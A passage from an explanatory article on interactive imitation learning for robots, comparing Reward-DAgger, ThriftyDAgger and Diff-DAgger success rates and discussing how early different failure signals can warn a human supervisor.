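| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
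| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| **Average** | 49% | 64% | 53% | 55% |

A single run changes the result on a task by five percentage points, so differences on individual tasks mean little. Reward-DAgger did best on average, but with 80 runs per method, chance could still have affected the averages considerably. Li and colleagues also report that ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often raised alarms in successful runs, while Reward-DAgger rarely did.

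The reward model can make mistakes too. Replacing it with another one under the same settings lowered final success from 80% to 70% in stacking and from 40% to 25% in the marker task. Covariate shift therefore remains a concern, although a model trained on many tasks should have fewer gaps than one trained on a few dozen demonstrations.

### How early can each signal warn?

Reward-DAgger responds only after something has started to go wrong. In simulation, the short window covers about 4 seconds and the long one about 11, and neither rule can trigger a request until its window is full. If the robot makes good progress and then stalls, the earlier progress keeps the long window's correlation positive for a while. On the two tasks not used to choose the setting, alarms in failing runs came an average of 14 and 16 seconds after the start, in runs of at most 40 seconds. Li and colleagues acknowledge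 that this makes the method unsuitable where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. For instance, if a robot hangs up a full mug of coffee, estimated progress may rise until the coffee spills.

Whether the other signals can warn earlier depends on the cause of the failure:

| Cause | Novelty | Predicted departure from the supervisor | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hole with little clearance | No warning | Before the error, if it will exceed the fixed limit | Before the peg jams, once it is badly lined up |
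| A bend that a linear policy can't follow | No warning | Before the car leaves the road | Before the car leaves the road, if earlier runs failed there |
| Inconsistent labels that average to a bad action | No warning | Before the collision | Before the collision, if earlier runs ended in one |
| Information that the robot lacks | No warning | Only an average risk | Only an average risk |
| A state far from all training data | Before the policy acts | Unreliable | Unreliable |

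A better predictor can't solve the problem when the robot lacks the necessary information. Suppose one in ten parked cars pulls out, and the robot's camera can't detect the flashing indicators on those cars. The best possible estimate is then a 10% chance of pulling out for every parked car. The robot can ask for help at all of them or at none, but it can't ask only at the ones that will pull out.

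A warning must also come early enough for the human to act on it. FIRE stops the robot while it waits for the human, so Ablett and colleagues limit their method to slow tasks. A car can't simply stop in fast traffic, so Zhang and Cho trained one version of SafeDAgger's classifier to predict the policy's error a second in advance, which at 20 metres per second gives the human 20 metres of road in which to take the wheel. They report a similar trend in the results.
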